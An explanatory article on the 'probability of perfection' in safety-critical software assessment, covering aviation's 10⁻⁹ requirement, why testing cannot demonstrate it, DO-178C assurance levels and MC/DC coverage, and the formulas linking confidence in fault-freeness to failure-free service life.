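# Probability of Perfection: From Extreme Scrutiny of Software to Confidence in Safety Claims

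## Why critical software is examined and not only tested

In safety engineering, the probability of perfection of a piece of software is the probability that it contains no fault that could cause a dangerous failure, however long it runs. The idea was developed by engineers who work on systems such as aircraft flight controls and reactor shutdown systems, mainly Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City, University of London, and John Rushby of SRI International, a research institute in California. They were trying to explain why regulators want this software to fail less often than anyone could measure, yet accept evidence that comes largely from people reading and analysing requirements, designs and code, which doesn't yield a failure rate.

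### Failures, faults and demands

A failure occurs when a running system violates a stated safety property. A fault is the mistake in the requirements, design or code that causes the failure, and it can remain in a program for decades before circumstances trigger it.

Some systems, such as autopilots, work continuously, and engineers give their failures as a rate per hour. Others act only when needed. The natural unit for these is the demand, an occasion on which the system must act correctly, and the natural measure is the probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that the system fails on a randomly selected demand from real use. The choice of unit is partly a matter of convenience. Flight controls are most likely to fail dangerously at take-off and landing, so Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, suggested that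 a rate per flight, which in effect treats each flight as one demand, may suit them better than a rate per hour.

Software doesn't wear out as a pump does, so it is not obvious that it should have a failure probability at all. Butler and Finelli, two NASA engineers, granted in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that a program is in this sense either correct or incorrect. But nobody can predict the order in which its inputs will arrive. If a program mishandles a landing whenever a certain sensor restarts during a strong crosswind, nobody knows which flight will next meet those conditions.

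Safety engineers call failures of this kind "systematic", in contrast to the "random" failures of worn hardware. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, objected that the word misleads people into thinking they can do without probabilities. Although the fault is deterministic, the circumstances that activate it arise at random. A program's failure probability is the probability of meeting those circumstances, so it depends on both the program and how it is used. For example, the same landing software has a higher pfd at a windier airport.

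### Where one in a billion comes from

The best-known numerical requirement comes from civil aviation. A catastrophic failure condition is one that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the airplane. Under *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the American aviation regulator, the FAA, such a condition must be "extremely improbable", meaning that it is not expected to occur during the total operational life of all airplanes of the type. When engineers quantify this, they use a probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less.

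Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, showed how the figure follows from the size of a fleet:

- 100 airplanes × 3,000 hours a year × 33 years ≈ 10⁷ flight hours
- 10 subsystems × 10 potentially catastrophic failures in each = 100 failure conditions
- 1 ÷ (10⁷ × 100) = 10⁻⁹ per hour for each condition

At exactly this rate, the expected number of catastrophic failures over the life of the fleet is one, counting all hundred kinds. That is the limit of what could be called "not anticipated", and larger fleets would exceed it. Littlewood and Strigini cited a calculation that a single system failing at 10⁻⁹ per hour on 1,000 aircraft would have about a 0.1 chance of at least one failure over 30 years. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, estimate that a modern airliner type makes 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights of about 90 minutes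 each over its lifetime. At the top of that range, one failure condition at 10⁻⁹ per hour would be expected to occur once or twice. It is hard to argue for a looser requirement, even if this one sounds extravagant.

The 10⁻⁹ figure was originally derived differently. According to the FAA's guidance, British regulators working on Concorde in the 1960s took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, or 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. They then assumed there were no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the 10⁻⁷ equally among them, which gave 10⁻⁹ for each. The hundred is a round guess in both derivations. The FAA treats the result as an aid to engineering judgment, so an applicant whose calculations meet 10⁻⁹ has still not complied if experience shows that the failure can happen.

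### How far testing can go

The most direct way to estimate a failure probability is to run the software on demands that match real use in kind and proportion, and count the failures. This works for modest targets. Littlewood calculated that about 4,600 demands without a failure justify 99% confidence that the probability of failure on demand is no worse than 10⁻³, and that 10⁻⁴ requires about 46,000. Engineers ran the larger test on the protection software of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Rushby puts the method's practical limit at around 10⁻⁴.

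Aviation's target lies far beyond that. Butler and Finelli considered software that may fail once in a billion ten-hour flights, which means a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. A tester who runs one copy until it fails once should expect to wait 1,141,550 years. Ten copies side by side bring this down to 114,155 years, and 10,000 copies to 114. They doubted that anyone could often afford more than ten, and a single observed failure is a poor basis for an estimate anyway. (Their requirement is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour. For that rate, as Bloomfield and Rushby reckon it, one copy needs around 115,000 years.)

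Perhaps a much shorter test, with no failures in it, would still tell the assessor a good deal. Littlewood and Strigini worked out how little it tells. They assumed a constant failure rate λ, so that the chance of running for *t* hours without failure is e^(−λt), and an observer who begins with no opinion about λ and treats every value as equally credible. After *t*₀ hours without failure, Bayes' rule gives

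P(no failure in the next *t* hours) = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, the probability is one half. After a thousand failure-free hours, there is an even chance of another thousand without failure, about one chance in eleven of another ten thousand, and one in a million of reaching 10⁹ hours. This way of representing ignorance is open to dispute, as Littlewood and Strigini admitted, but the alternatives change the result only by small factors, while the shortfall from 10⁹ hours is several orders of magnitude.

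Fixing the faults that testing reveals does not close the gap either. Littlewood and Strigini examined test data from a command and control system. Total running time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers find the frequent faults first, and the rest take longer and longer to appear. In some large IBM systems, about a third of the faults were so rare that each would cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running.

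Butler and Finelli noted an exception. If a system receives one input a day in service and testers can try one every tenth of a second, the 1.1 million years of testing shrink to 1.32 years. But flight control software, which has to meet the requirement of 10⁻⁹ per hour, receives ten or more inputs a second, so the exception doesn't apply to it.

The Bayesian calculation assumed an observer who started with no opinion. An observer who already had good reason to think the software extremely reliable would finish with a much stronger belief, but most of that belief would have been there at the start. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer who wants a median time to failure of 10⁶ hours but will test for only 10³ hours must already believe in the 10⁶ figure before the test begins. The grounds for such a belief must therefore come from somewhere other than the test.

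### What the standards require instead

Regulators accept this in practice. The FAA recognizes in its guidance that exhaustive testing of complex, integrated systems may be impossible, because nobody can determine all the states, or impractical, because there are too many tests to run. Developers may then rely on "development assurance", a planned set of activities for finding and correcting mistakes in requirements, design and implementation. For airborne software, the usual reference is DO-178C, which appeared in December 2011. Holloway recounts in *Making the Implicit Explicit* that its predecessor, DO-178B, had been the main route to approval for about two decades.

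DO-178C sorts software into levels by the worst effect of its failure, from A (catastrophic) down to E (no effect on safety). For levels A to D, the developer must meet a list of objectives, such as showing that tests have exercised the code to a stated degree. The table lists the number of objectives for each level, as reported in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014), beside the FAA's probability ranges.

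| Worst effect of failure | Tolerated probability per flight hour, in order of magnitude | Software level | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ or less | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ or less | B | 69 |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ or less | C | 62 |
| Minor | 10⁻³ or less | D | 26 |

The probabilities apply to failure conditions of the aircraft's systems. DO-178C gives no failure probability for the software itself. The committee behind an earlier edition said it had looked for a way to set numerical requirements for the errors left after verification, but had found no method that deserved enough confidence. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that the regulator needs a very low failure probability, that nobody can demonstrate it, and that the regulator therefore certifies on other grounds that fall short. In 2000, Littlewood still argued that good practice is surely necessary but that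 nobody had evidence it was sufficient.

The table shows that Level B has seven more objectives than Level C, and Level A has two more than Level B, yet each step lowers the tolerated probability a hundredfold. Rushby asked how the extra objectives in DO-178B, whose counts differ slightly, could produce such reductions. The step to Level A troubled him most. It adds a stricter measure of how thoroughly the tests exercise the decisions in the code. Developers derive those tests from the requirements rather than sampling them from real flights, so a clean result does not provide an estimate of the failure rate.

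A clean review leaves critical software unchanged but entitles people to be more confident in it. Removing more faults can't be the reason for more scrutiny because, as Rushby and his co-authors remark, nobody expects to find faults in this kind of software at the assurance stage, and finding some would cast serious doubt on the whole development. The question is what the review entitles people to be confident of.

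They considered two answers. More scrutiny might justify belief in fewer faults, and so in a lower failure rate, or it might justify stronger belief in one fixed claim. They chose the second, and their claim was that the software has no faults of the relevant kind. Although this looks more ambitious, it avoids having to turn a number of faults into a failure rate. Nobody knows how to do that, since one remaining fault may cause a failure every day or once in 5,000 years, but if there are no faults the failure rate is zero.

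### Perfection, correctness and confidence

Littlewood introduced this claim and called it perfection. Software is perfect if it will never suffer a failure of the stated kind, however much it is used. A program that sometimes garbles a maintenance log may therefore still be perfect with respect to catastrophic failures.

Engineers judge correctness against written requirements, which may be wrong. Software that faithfully implements a dangerous requirement is correct but imperfect. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reports that no accident to a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify software against its requirements, and that the failures trace back to the requirements themselves. It cites the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a flagrant case, in which an automatic control function relied on a single sensor and its designers had not dealt with the hazard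 of a false reading. Perfection is much harder to establish than correctness because a claim of perfection must also rule out mistakes in the requirements.

Few assessors (the people or bodies who judge whether the evidence justifies a safety claim) would declare software perfect, but Rushby suggests they might concede that it is *possibly* perfect, and more probably so after Level A scrutiny than after Level B. Confidence here means an assessor's degree of belief that a claim is true, expressed as a probability. It is separate from any failure probability mentioned in the claim. In "The pfd is below 10⁻⁴, with 95% confidence", 10⁻⁴ is the limit claimed for the system's failure probability, and 95% is the assessor's confidence in that claim, which means the assessor expects to be wrong about such claims one time in twenty.

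The two numbers correspond to two kinds of uncertainty, which Rushby explains with a coin. Even if a coin is known to be fair, nobody can predict the next toss, and no amount of study will change that. This kind of chance is called aleatory uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is incomplete knowledge of the world, such as not knowing whether the coin is fair. The coin has a definite bias, which repeated tossing will gradually reveal. For software, chance determines whether the next flight brings the circumstances that activate a fault. Uncertainty about whether the software contains such a fault is epistemic, because the answer is already fixed but the assessor's knowledge of it is incomplete.

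A finished program either is perfect or is not, so its probability of perfection needs explaining. Rushby suggests imagining all the programs that comparable teams might have written for the same problem with comparable methods. The probability of perfection is the chance that one picked at random is perfect. It is lower for harder problems and higher where the engineering and scrutiny were better. An assessor does not know this probability and has to form a belief about it from the evidence.

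According to this theory, successful scrutiny raises the probability that the software contains no dangerous fault. Software without such a fault cannot fail dangerously, so the probability of a dangerous failure is at most the probability that the software contains such a fault.

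## Theory: what a probability of perfection implies about future failures

Suppose an assessor has settled on a probability of perfection, Pp, for a piece of software. Working out what this implies for future failures takes little more than the law of total probability, which adds up an event's probability over cases that exclude one another. In the derivation that Rushby and colleagues give, the software is either perfect or faulty:

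P(failure on a demand) = P(failure | perfect) × Pp + P(failure | faulty) × (1 − Pp)

The upright bar means "given that". Perfect software doesn't fail, so the first product is zero. If *q* stands for the probability that the software, if faulty, fails on a randomly selected demand, what remains is

pfd = (1 − Pp) × *q*

Since *q* cannot exceed 1, the pfd cannot exceed 1 − Pp. This bound alone is of little use for a single flight, because an assessor who wanted a pfd bound of 10⁻⁹ would have to put the chance of a fault at one in a billion.

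Over a long period the result is more interesting. Perfect software survives any number of demands. Faulty software gets through one demand with probability 1 − *q* and, if the demands are independent of one another, through *n* of them with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. So

P(no failure in *n* demands) = Pp + (1 − Pp) × (1 − *q*)ⁿ

As *n* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, so the chance of survival approaches Pp but never falls below it. If Pp = 0.9 and *q* = 0.001, the chance of surviving 100 demands is 0.99, falling to 0.94 for 1,000 and 0.90 for 10,000 or ten million. Software that certainly has a fault with the same *q* has a 0.90 chance of surviving 100 demands, 0.37 for 1,000, and about one in 20,000 for 10,000.

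In practice nobody knows *q*, so an assessor can assign probabilities to its possible values and average (1 − *q*)ⁿ over them. The chance of survival is still at least Pp. Putting the average *q* into the formula instead never overstates the chance of survival, because (1 − *q*)ⁿ is convex in *q*. An assessor who won't estimate the probability of perfection can set Pp to zero, which is also pessimistic.

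### A reactor, an airliner and a car

The formula matters most when a system will face far more demands than anyone can test. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, compared three systems. The first is a reactor protection system that faces two demands a year for 30 years. The second is a flight-critical system on an airliner type, with 400 aircraft each making 300 flights a year for 30 years. The third is a critical system in a car model that sells a million copies, each making 300 trips a year for ten years. For each, they calculated the chance of a lifetime without failure, assuming that the pfd is known and perfection is ruled out. The last column of the table applies the same formula in reverse.

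| System | Demands in its lifetime | Survival if pfd = 10⁻³ | Survival if pfd = 10⁻⁷ | Survival if pfd = 10⁻⁹ | pfd needed for 90% survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor protection | 60 | 0.94 | 0.999994 | almost 1 | 1.8 × 10⁻³ |
| Airliner type | 3.6 million | almost 0 | 0.70 | 0.996 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Car model | 3 billion | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.05 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |

For the reactor, an ordinary failure-rate argument is enough, because testing can demonstrate a pfd of 10⁻³, which gives a better than 90% chance that the system never fails in service. For the airliner, even a demonstrated pfd of 10⁻⁷ would leave a 30% chance of at least one catastrophic failure, and for the car, 10⁻⁹ would leave a 95% chance.

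A 90% probability of perfection gives at least a 90% chance of survival in all three cases, so the assessor does not need to know how many cars the manufacturer will sell or how long people will drive them. *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (Zhao, 2016) makes the same point using a 99% chance of survival. Achieving that chance over 100 demands requires a pfd of 10⁻⁴, achieving it over 1,000 demands requires 10⁻⁵, and the required pfd keeps falling as the lifetime grows, whereas 99% confidence in perfection is enough for any lifetime.

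Testing becomes infeasible for systems that face many demands, because the number of tests needed grows in proportion to the number of demands in the system's lifetime. For any system, an assessor needs about 44 times as many failure-free tests as lifetime demands to be 99% confident, from those tests alone, that the pfd is low enough for a 90% chance of surviving the lifetime. This is about 2,600 demands for the reactor, which is practicable, but nearly 160 million flights for the airliner, which is not.

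The Airbus A320 series had made over 62 million flights by the time Rushby and colleagues wrote in 2014. A system with a pfd of exactly 10⁻⁹ per flight would have about a 0.94 chance of completing that many flights without failure, and a 0.37 chance of completing a billion. A 90% probability of perfection gives at least a 0.9 chance of no failures over any number of flights, so a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, even if known for certain, would be the stronger guarantee only up to about 105 million flights.

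How high Pp must be is a separate judgment. Bertolino and Strigini took a 10% chance of failure as one possible meaning of the American regulator's phrase "not anticipated to occur", and Rushby and colleagues suggested 99% confidence in perfection, or whatever threshold the phrase implies. The arithmetic behind 10⁻⁹ supports the stricter figure. If a fleet flies 10⁷ hours and each of its hundred catastrophic failure conditions has a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, each condition has a 1% chance of occurring. If the software behind each condition had only a 90% probability of perfection, we would expect the software behind ten of the hundred to contain a fault.

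### What a high probability of perfection leaves open

A Pp of 0.9 does not specify how often the software would fail if it were imperfect. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) gives the example of avionics software with a 90% chance of having no catastrophic fault and, if it does have one, a 1% chance of failing on each flight. Strigini and Povyakalo thought people would probably find this unacceptable, even though the 90% alone could satisfy the requirement that a catastrophic failure is not anticipated in the life of the aircraft type.

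A 90% confidence in perfection does not imply a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. By the first formula, the risk on the first flight is 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 1,000, which is several hundred thousand times the risk that a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour gives for a 90-minute flight. To bring the average risk on the first flight down to 10⁻⁹ with Pp at 0.9, *q* would have to be 10⁻⁸ or less.

Most of the danger comes at the start of the lifetime. Bertolino and Strigini's fleet of 400 aircraft makes about 330 flights a day. If the software has the fault, the first failure has a 96% chance of happening on the first day of full service. The overall chance of survival falls from 1 to roughly 0.90 within that day and then stays there for thirty years. The lifetime figure would look the same if the fault caused failures a thousand times less often, although the difference would matter to passengers.

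The probability of surviving 1,000 flights is just above 0.90. It would also be a mistake to treat 1 in 1,000 as a constant, independent risk on every flight, which would give 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 0.37. The flights are not independent because the same fault, present or absent from the start, affects them all, and the average risk for a single flight hides this.

Bertolino and Strigini gave two examples of software that was developed for very high reliability but turned out to be badly faulty. The first delivered version of the Space Shuttle's software had a fault that would upset synchronisation more than once in a hundred start-ups. The guidance system of the Ariane 5 rocket had a fault that was certain to cause the loss of the mission, and a single realistic test would have revealed that something was wrong. So even an assessor with 99% confidence in perfection has reason to run tests, if only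 to check that the software is not badly faulty.

To remedy this, Strigini and Povyakalo add a second claim, that the pfd would be low even if there were a fault. The claimed pfd can be far higher than 10⁻⁹. For example, with Pp at 0.9 and *q* at 10⁻⁵, the chance of any failure in the first 1,000 flights is about 1 in 1,000, compared with nearly 1 in 10 when *q* is 1%. If those flights pass without failure, the assessor has grounds to be more confident about later ones.

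### One program or all the programs a process might produce

In Strigini and Povyakalo's example, the program that the developers delivered has a failure probability of either zero or 1 in 100. The figure of 1 in 1,000 is a weighted average of the two, so nobody could observe it by flying one aircraft type. Its meaning depends on what Pp is a probability of.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, interpret Pp as the proportion of perfect programs among all those a process might produce for a given problem, with each program weighted by its probability of being produced. An assessor can be uncertain about this proportion, so it makes sense to be, for example, 95% confident that it is at least 90%.

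Pp can also mean a degree of belief that the particular program being assessed is perfect. Zhao, who separated the two readings, pointed out that it makes no sense to attach a further confidence level to this belief, such as being 95% confident in one's own 90% confidence. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto on how to write assurance cases (structured arguments that link evidence to a claim such as safety), adopts this reading.

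The formulas hold whether Pp is read as a share of products or as a degree of belief, but the two readings have different uses. If Pp is a share of 0.9, then about 90 of every 100 products of that kind would never fail dangerously, however long they were in service. Zhao suggests that a policy maker needs this share when setting rules for a whole class of systems. A regulator who has to approve or reject one system needs the degree of belief that this system is perfect.

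The share of a process's programs that are perfect is often the best available guide to the belief that a new one will be. Suppose an assessor thinks there is an 80% chance that a process yields perfect programs 95% of the time, and a 20% chance that it does so only half the time. If the new program is another draw from that process, the assessor's belief that it is perfect should be the weighted average, 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86. Rushby and colleagues wanted to question certifiers about such shares by asking how many of 100 systems that had met all seven objectives in one section of DO-178C might ever fail because of flawed low-level requirements.

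It is hard to establish that the program is "just one more draw". Strigini and Povyakalo warn that an assessor can never be certain that the current product isn't an anomaly among the earlier ones, for example because the problem was harder this time. Evidence about the particular program also matters more than the record of earlier programs. If a reviewer finds a dangerous fault in it, the probability that this version is perfect drops to zero, while the estimated share of perfect programs may hardly change. That share is also hard to estimate, since earlier products that have never failed may still contain faults.

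### What the formulas assume

The derivation rests on five assumptions:

- Failures of the stated kind come only from faults in the requirements, design or code. Littlewood and Rushby set hardware breakdowns aside, on the grounds that engineers understand them better and that they contribute little by comparison. A calculation for the whole system has to add them back.
- The safety properties are the right ones. If the list of dangerous events leaves one out, software can be perfect with respect to the list and still kill people. Littlewood and Rushby take the properties to be correct in their basic calculation and count any doubt about them as part of the assessor's uncertainty.
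- The software and the range of demands stay fixed. A modified program is a new program with its own Pp.
- The demands are independent, and a faulty program has the same probability *q* of failing on each of them.
- The assessor's number is well founded. The formulas will turn a careless 0.9 into a lifetime prediction just as readily as a careful one.

The third assumption fixes which demands can occur but not how often each occurs. A failure rate measured at one airport may be wrong for a windier one, but a perfect program remains perfect there if the range of demands the assessor considered included the stronger winds. Strigini and Povyakalo count this as an advantage for component makers, who could make one claim about a product and apply it to every use with the same range of demands and the same required responses.

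Only the term (1 − *q*)ⁿ, the chance that faulty software survives *n* demands without failing, needs the fourth assumption, independence between demands. The formula for a single demand involves no sequence, and the floor at Pp holds however the demands are related, because perfect software survives them all. Bertolino and Strigini made independence more plausible by counting a whole flight, or a whole episode in which the reactor needs shutting down, as one demand, since failures a second apart may well have the same cause.

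Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, replaced the term with one that allows for clustering. In their model *x* is the pfd and λ is the probability that another failure follows a failure. The chance of *n* demands without failure is then

(1 − *x*) × (1 − (1 − λ)*x* / (1 − *x*))ⁿ⁻¹

If λ equals *x*, failures are independent and the expression reduces to (1 − *x*)ⁿ. If λ is 1, failures never stop once they start, and the expression is 1 − *x* for every *n*. With a pfd of 1%, the chance of surviving 1,000 demands is about 0.00004 in the first case and 0.99 in the second.

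Wrongly assuming that failures are independent can be dangerous, depending on what the assessor uses the assumption for. When failures cluster, the probability that faulty software survives a long run is higher than (1 − *q*)ⁿ, so the formula gives a pessimistic prediction of survival for a given *q*. For the same reason, a long run of tests without failure is weaker evidence that *q* is small. Salako and Zhao found that an assessor who assumes independence when learning from tests can end up extremely optimistic.

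Salako and Muhammad (2025) still model demands as independent in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, though they cite results in which small departures from independence have a large effect. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), even when demands are correlated, confidence that the pfd is below some bound is never smaller than confidence that the software is free of faults.

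As for the fifth assumption, Bertolino and Strigini thought a Pp above 90% plausible for two kinds of claim. The first concerns a very simple program that people have checked with great effort, such as a few lines of code that compare a sensor reading with a threshold. The second is a narrow claim, where only a few well-understood kinds of behaviour could be dangerous and proofs or rigorous checks have ruled them out. In other cases they considered even moderate trust in perfection very difficult to obtain, and they noted that almost nobody was collecting the statistics that would support it.

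### The dispute between "statistical" and "perfectionist" assessors

Bertolino and Strigini wrote their paper because two groups of assessors were not engaging with each other's arguments. "Statistical" assessors infer a failure rate from realistic testing. They must trust that the test inputs resemble real use, which is hard to judge, and they usually assume that the software has faults. "Perfectionists" rely on good development practice, reviews, systematic testing and proof to convince themselves that it has none. They can't be certain, since many programs turn out to have bugs after rigorous checking, and a correct proof applies to an abstract description of the program, not to the real computer that runs it.

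The perfectionist view prevailed in industry, although few people stated it openly. In Bertolino and Strigini's experience, which they called limited, people who approve life-critical software think of an extra verification step as making dangerous defects less likely to be present, not as lowering an upper bound on the failure rate. Standards that prescribe such steps make sense on that view. If their writers expected dangerous faults to remain, they should have worried much more about how often those faults would cause failures. But risk analysts work with failure rates, so assessors translated evidence of good practice into a rate without justification.

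The survival formula combines both kinds of evidence to give the chance that the system gets through its working life. Tests and operating data bear on *q*, while scrutiny bears mainly on Pp. Perfectionists' evidence therefore has a legitimate role, which grows with the length of the service life, but they have to defend a probability of perfection instead of claiming certainty. Bertolino and Strigini insisted on scientific evidence, usually statistical, of how well the verification methods work.

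Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, argued that software does not have a failure rate in the way that hardware does, and that an engineer who asks for its reliability should get the answer "1" or "0". They objected mainly to the Bernoulli process, which assumes that every demand has the same probability of failure and that outcomes are independent. One of their counterexamples is a program with a 16-bit counter that wraps round to zero, so it works 65,535 times and fails the next time. Another is a program that mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run without fault for 35,040 hours by the end of 28 February 2020 and failed the next day.

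Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that these examples violate the conditions for using the model. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, object to the calendar example on the grounds that a tester of date-dependent software must sample the dates on which it will run, and that failing to do so is a textbook mistake. They defend the Bernoulli process for reactor protection, where a year may pass between demands. Daniels and Tudor partly agree about simple systems, allowing that the process may suit a simple interlock that keeps no memory of earlier runs.

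Neither counterexample affects the floor at Pp. A program with an overflowing counter or a bad calendar is faulty, so it belongs to the 1 − Pp case, where the assumption of a constant *q* was always doubtful. A reader of the code might well notice either fault, while years of clean operation would not reveal it. "1 or 0" correctly describes the program if it refers to surviving an unlimited number of demands. But the assessor who has to decide before the first flight doesn't know which value applies, and Pp expresses how likely it is to be 1.

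The sharpest disagreement is over what good practice has already proved. Daniels and Tudor hold that nearly 30 years of service show DO-178B and DO-178C to be sufficient for the software side of certification. Littlewood and Strigini answer that this is itself a loose statistical argument. To make it properly, one would have to show that most systems built to the standard achieved the required failure rates, and that they did so because they followed the standard. One could then state a rough probability that the same methods will succeed on the next aircraft type. Littlewood and Strigini would welcome such a number, but they expect that by itself it would almost certainly leave too high a chance of catastrophe over the type's lifetime. Evidence from testing and operation could then reduce that chance.

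## Evidence from reviews, standards and the record of earlier products

To quantify good practice, an assessor has to know what reviewers and analysts do and which faults they miss. In *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests*, McDermid (2014) separates two sources of doubt: the requirements may be wrong because engineers misunderstood the physical system or its surroundings, or the program may not meet the requirements. Most activities in a standard such as DO-178C deal with the program.

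### What each activity can reveal

To validate requirements, engineers ask whether the system would be safe if the software met every one of them. German (2003), in *Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned*, described this work on British military aircraft projects. Analysts who worked from the bottom up listed between 700 and 1,500 hazards. Those who started from about ten kinds of accident and worked down arrived at around 100 significant hazards, a manageable number. This kind of review can expose contradictions and hazards for which nobody wrote a requirement, but not problems that none of the participants knows about, such as how volcanic dust affects a radar (McDermid's example).

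DO-178C leaves the safety analysis to other guidance. Graydon and Holloway point out in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that the standard accepts the requirements from that analysis as given and does not single out the ones that matter for safety. A program can therefore meet every objective in the standard and still be imperfect.

According to Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C*, developers must be able to trace each high-level requirement down to low-level requirements and source code, and trace the code back up. This helps them find requirements that nobody implemented and code that nobody asked for. German's analysts found surprising amounts of dead code, which can never run, in programs developed to Levels A and B of the earlier DO-178B. But a trace only records that somebody connected a line of code with a requirement, and the line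 may still be wrong.

Reviewers who did not write the code can in principle notice any kind of fault, including a misread requirement or a wrong formula, but they get tired and may share its author's assumptions. In German's experience, reading through the code was the most effective single technique, but it found at most 60% of the anomalies.

Static analysis means examining code without running it, usually with tools. These tools can detect a variable that the program reads before setting it, a calculation that overflows, or an output that depends on the wrong input. Some produce a formula for each path through the code, which an analyst compares with the specification. Mathematical proof is the most rigorous version of this. The results hold for all inputs, which no amount of testing can achieve, but they do not establish that the requirements were right or that the compiler translated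 the code correctly. German added that the tools had to analyse concurrent tasks one at a time, so engineers needed other tests for faults in how the tasks interact.

Structural coverage testing measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. Developers derive the tests from the requirements, run them, and look for code that they left untouched. At Level A the measure is modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. A decision is a true-or-false expression that determines what the program does next, and its conditions are the simple statements that make it up. To achieve MC/DC, the tests must

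- enter and leave the program at every entry and exit point,
- make every decision come out both true and false,
- make every condition both true and false, and
- show that each condition can change the outcome of its decision by itself.

Suppose an airliner's software allows reverse thrust only if the wheels carry weight and, in addition, either the wheels are spinning or the altimeter reads below ten feet. Four tests are enough:

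| Test | Weight on wheels | Wheels spinning | Below ten feet | Reverse thrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | allowed |
| 2 | no | yes | no | refused |
| 3 | yes | no | no | refused |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | allowed |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether there is weight on the wheels, tests 1 and 3 only in whether the wheels are spinning, and tests 3 and 4 only in altitude. Testing every combination of these three conditions would take eight tests. For a decision with ten conditions it would take 1,024, whereas MC/DC typically needs eleven. Level B requires only that each decision be tested with both a true and a false result, so tests 1 and 2 would be enough. But if a programmer wrote "above ten feet" instead of "below ten feet", those two tests would miss the mistake, because the wheels are spinning in both and altitude then doesn't affect the result. Test 3 would catch it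 because the wheels aren't spinning.

MC/DC measures coverage only of code that exists, so it can't reveal missing code. If the program should also have checked the position of the thrust levers and doesn't, the four tests still give full coverage. A test derived from the requirements would catch the omission if the requirements mention the levers. McDermid lists two further gaps in MC/DC, complicated data dependencies and run-time errors such as division by zero. Graydon and Holloway, writing after a 2014 workshop on whether safety standards work, noted that opinions about the value of MC/DC differ and that there is little public data.

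### Do higher levels leave fewer faults?

German's article contains the best-known comparison. British analysts applied static analysis to software for a military transport aircraft, the Lockheed C-130J. The programs ranged from 4 anomalies per thousand lines of code in the best to 500 in the worst, with no discernible difference between Level A and Level B software. German concluded that even the most extensive testing does not remove the anomalies that static analysis finds. If so, the extra testing at Level A would do little to justify a hundredfold reduction in the tolerated failure rate.

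Dewi Daniels, who later argued alongside Nick Tudor that software has no failure rate, led one of the teams that did the analysis. In *Thorough Test Suite?*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Daniels (2019) called German's inference flawed. Because time was short, the analysts had received the code before testing, and most of it had not been through the full DO-178B verification process. The anomalies had therefore not survived certification, and similar rates at Levels A and B are weak evidence about tests that developers had yet to run. Daniels (2014) also recalled, in *Autonomous Vehicles and "Hacking" Threats*, that the anomalies ranged from defects that affected safety of flight to spelling mistakes in documents. German put the share with safety implications at about 1%.

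This objection seems to me decisive against the comparison of levels, but the large differences between suppliers are still informative. In the worst program, which Daniels helped to analyse, the code didn't match the design and the design didn't match the requirements. Lockheed cancelled that supplier's contract.

McDermid suggested testing whether a standard's higher levels reduce uncertainty more than its lower ones, first through expert review and eventually with company data. Graydon and Holloway explain that company data are hard to get because manufacturers worry that competitors could copy their success or that somebody could use the data to sue them. There seem to be no public figures for the faults left in certified code at each assurance level, so an assessor has to arrive at a probability of perfection indirectly, by estimating how many faults the checks missed, examining earlier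 products of the same process, or asking experienced certifiers.

### Estimating the faults that checking missed

Bloomfield and Guerra, in *Process Modelling to Support Dependability Arguments*, treat development as a series of barriers. People introduce faults when they write the requirements, the design and the code, and each later check catches some of them. For faults of one type, if *R* is the number introduced and *D*₁, *D*₂ and so on are the shares that successive checks detect, the expected number remaining is

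*N* = *R* × (1 − *D*₁) × (1 − *D*₂) × …

Adding up the types gives the total. To get from there to a probability of perfection, one needs the chance that the number remaining is exactly zero. A common assumption is that the number of faults follows a Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur independently at some average rate, and that each fault escapes the checks independently. The number remaining then also follows a Poisson distribution, and

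Pp = e^(−*N*)

If developers introduce 20 dangerous faults on average and checking misses 1 in 200, then *N* = 20/200 = 0.1 and Pp is about 0.90. If checking misses 1 in 20 instead, *N* = 1 and Pp is about 0.37.

Three independent checks that each miss 17% of faults will together miss about 1 in 200, since 0.17³ ≈ 0.005. But if only 4.5% of the faults (less than one of the original twenty) are invisible to all three checks, perhaps because everyone works from the same mistaken requirement, the overall miss rate rises to about 1 in 20.

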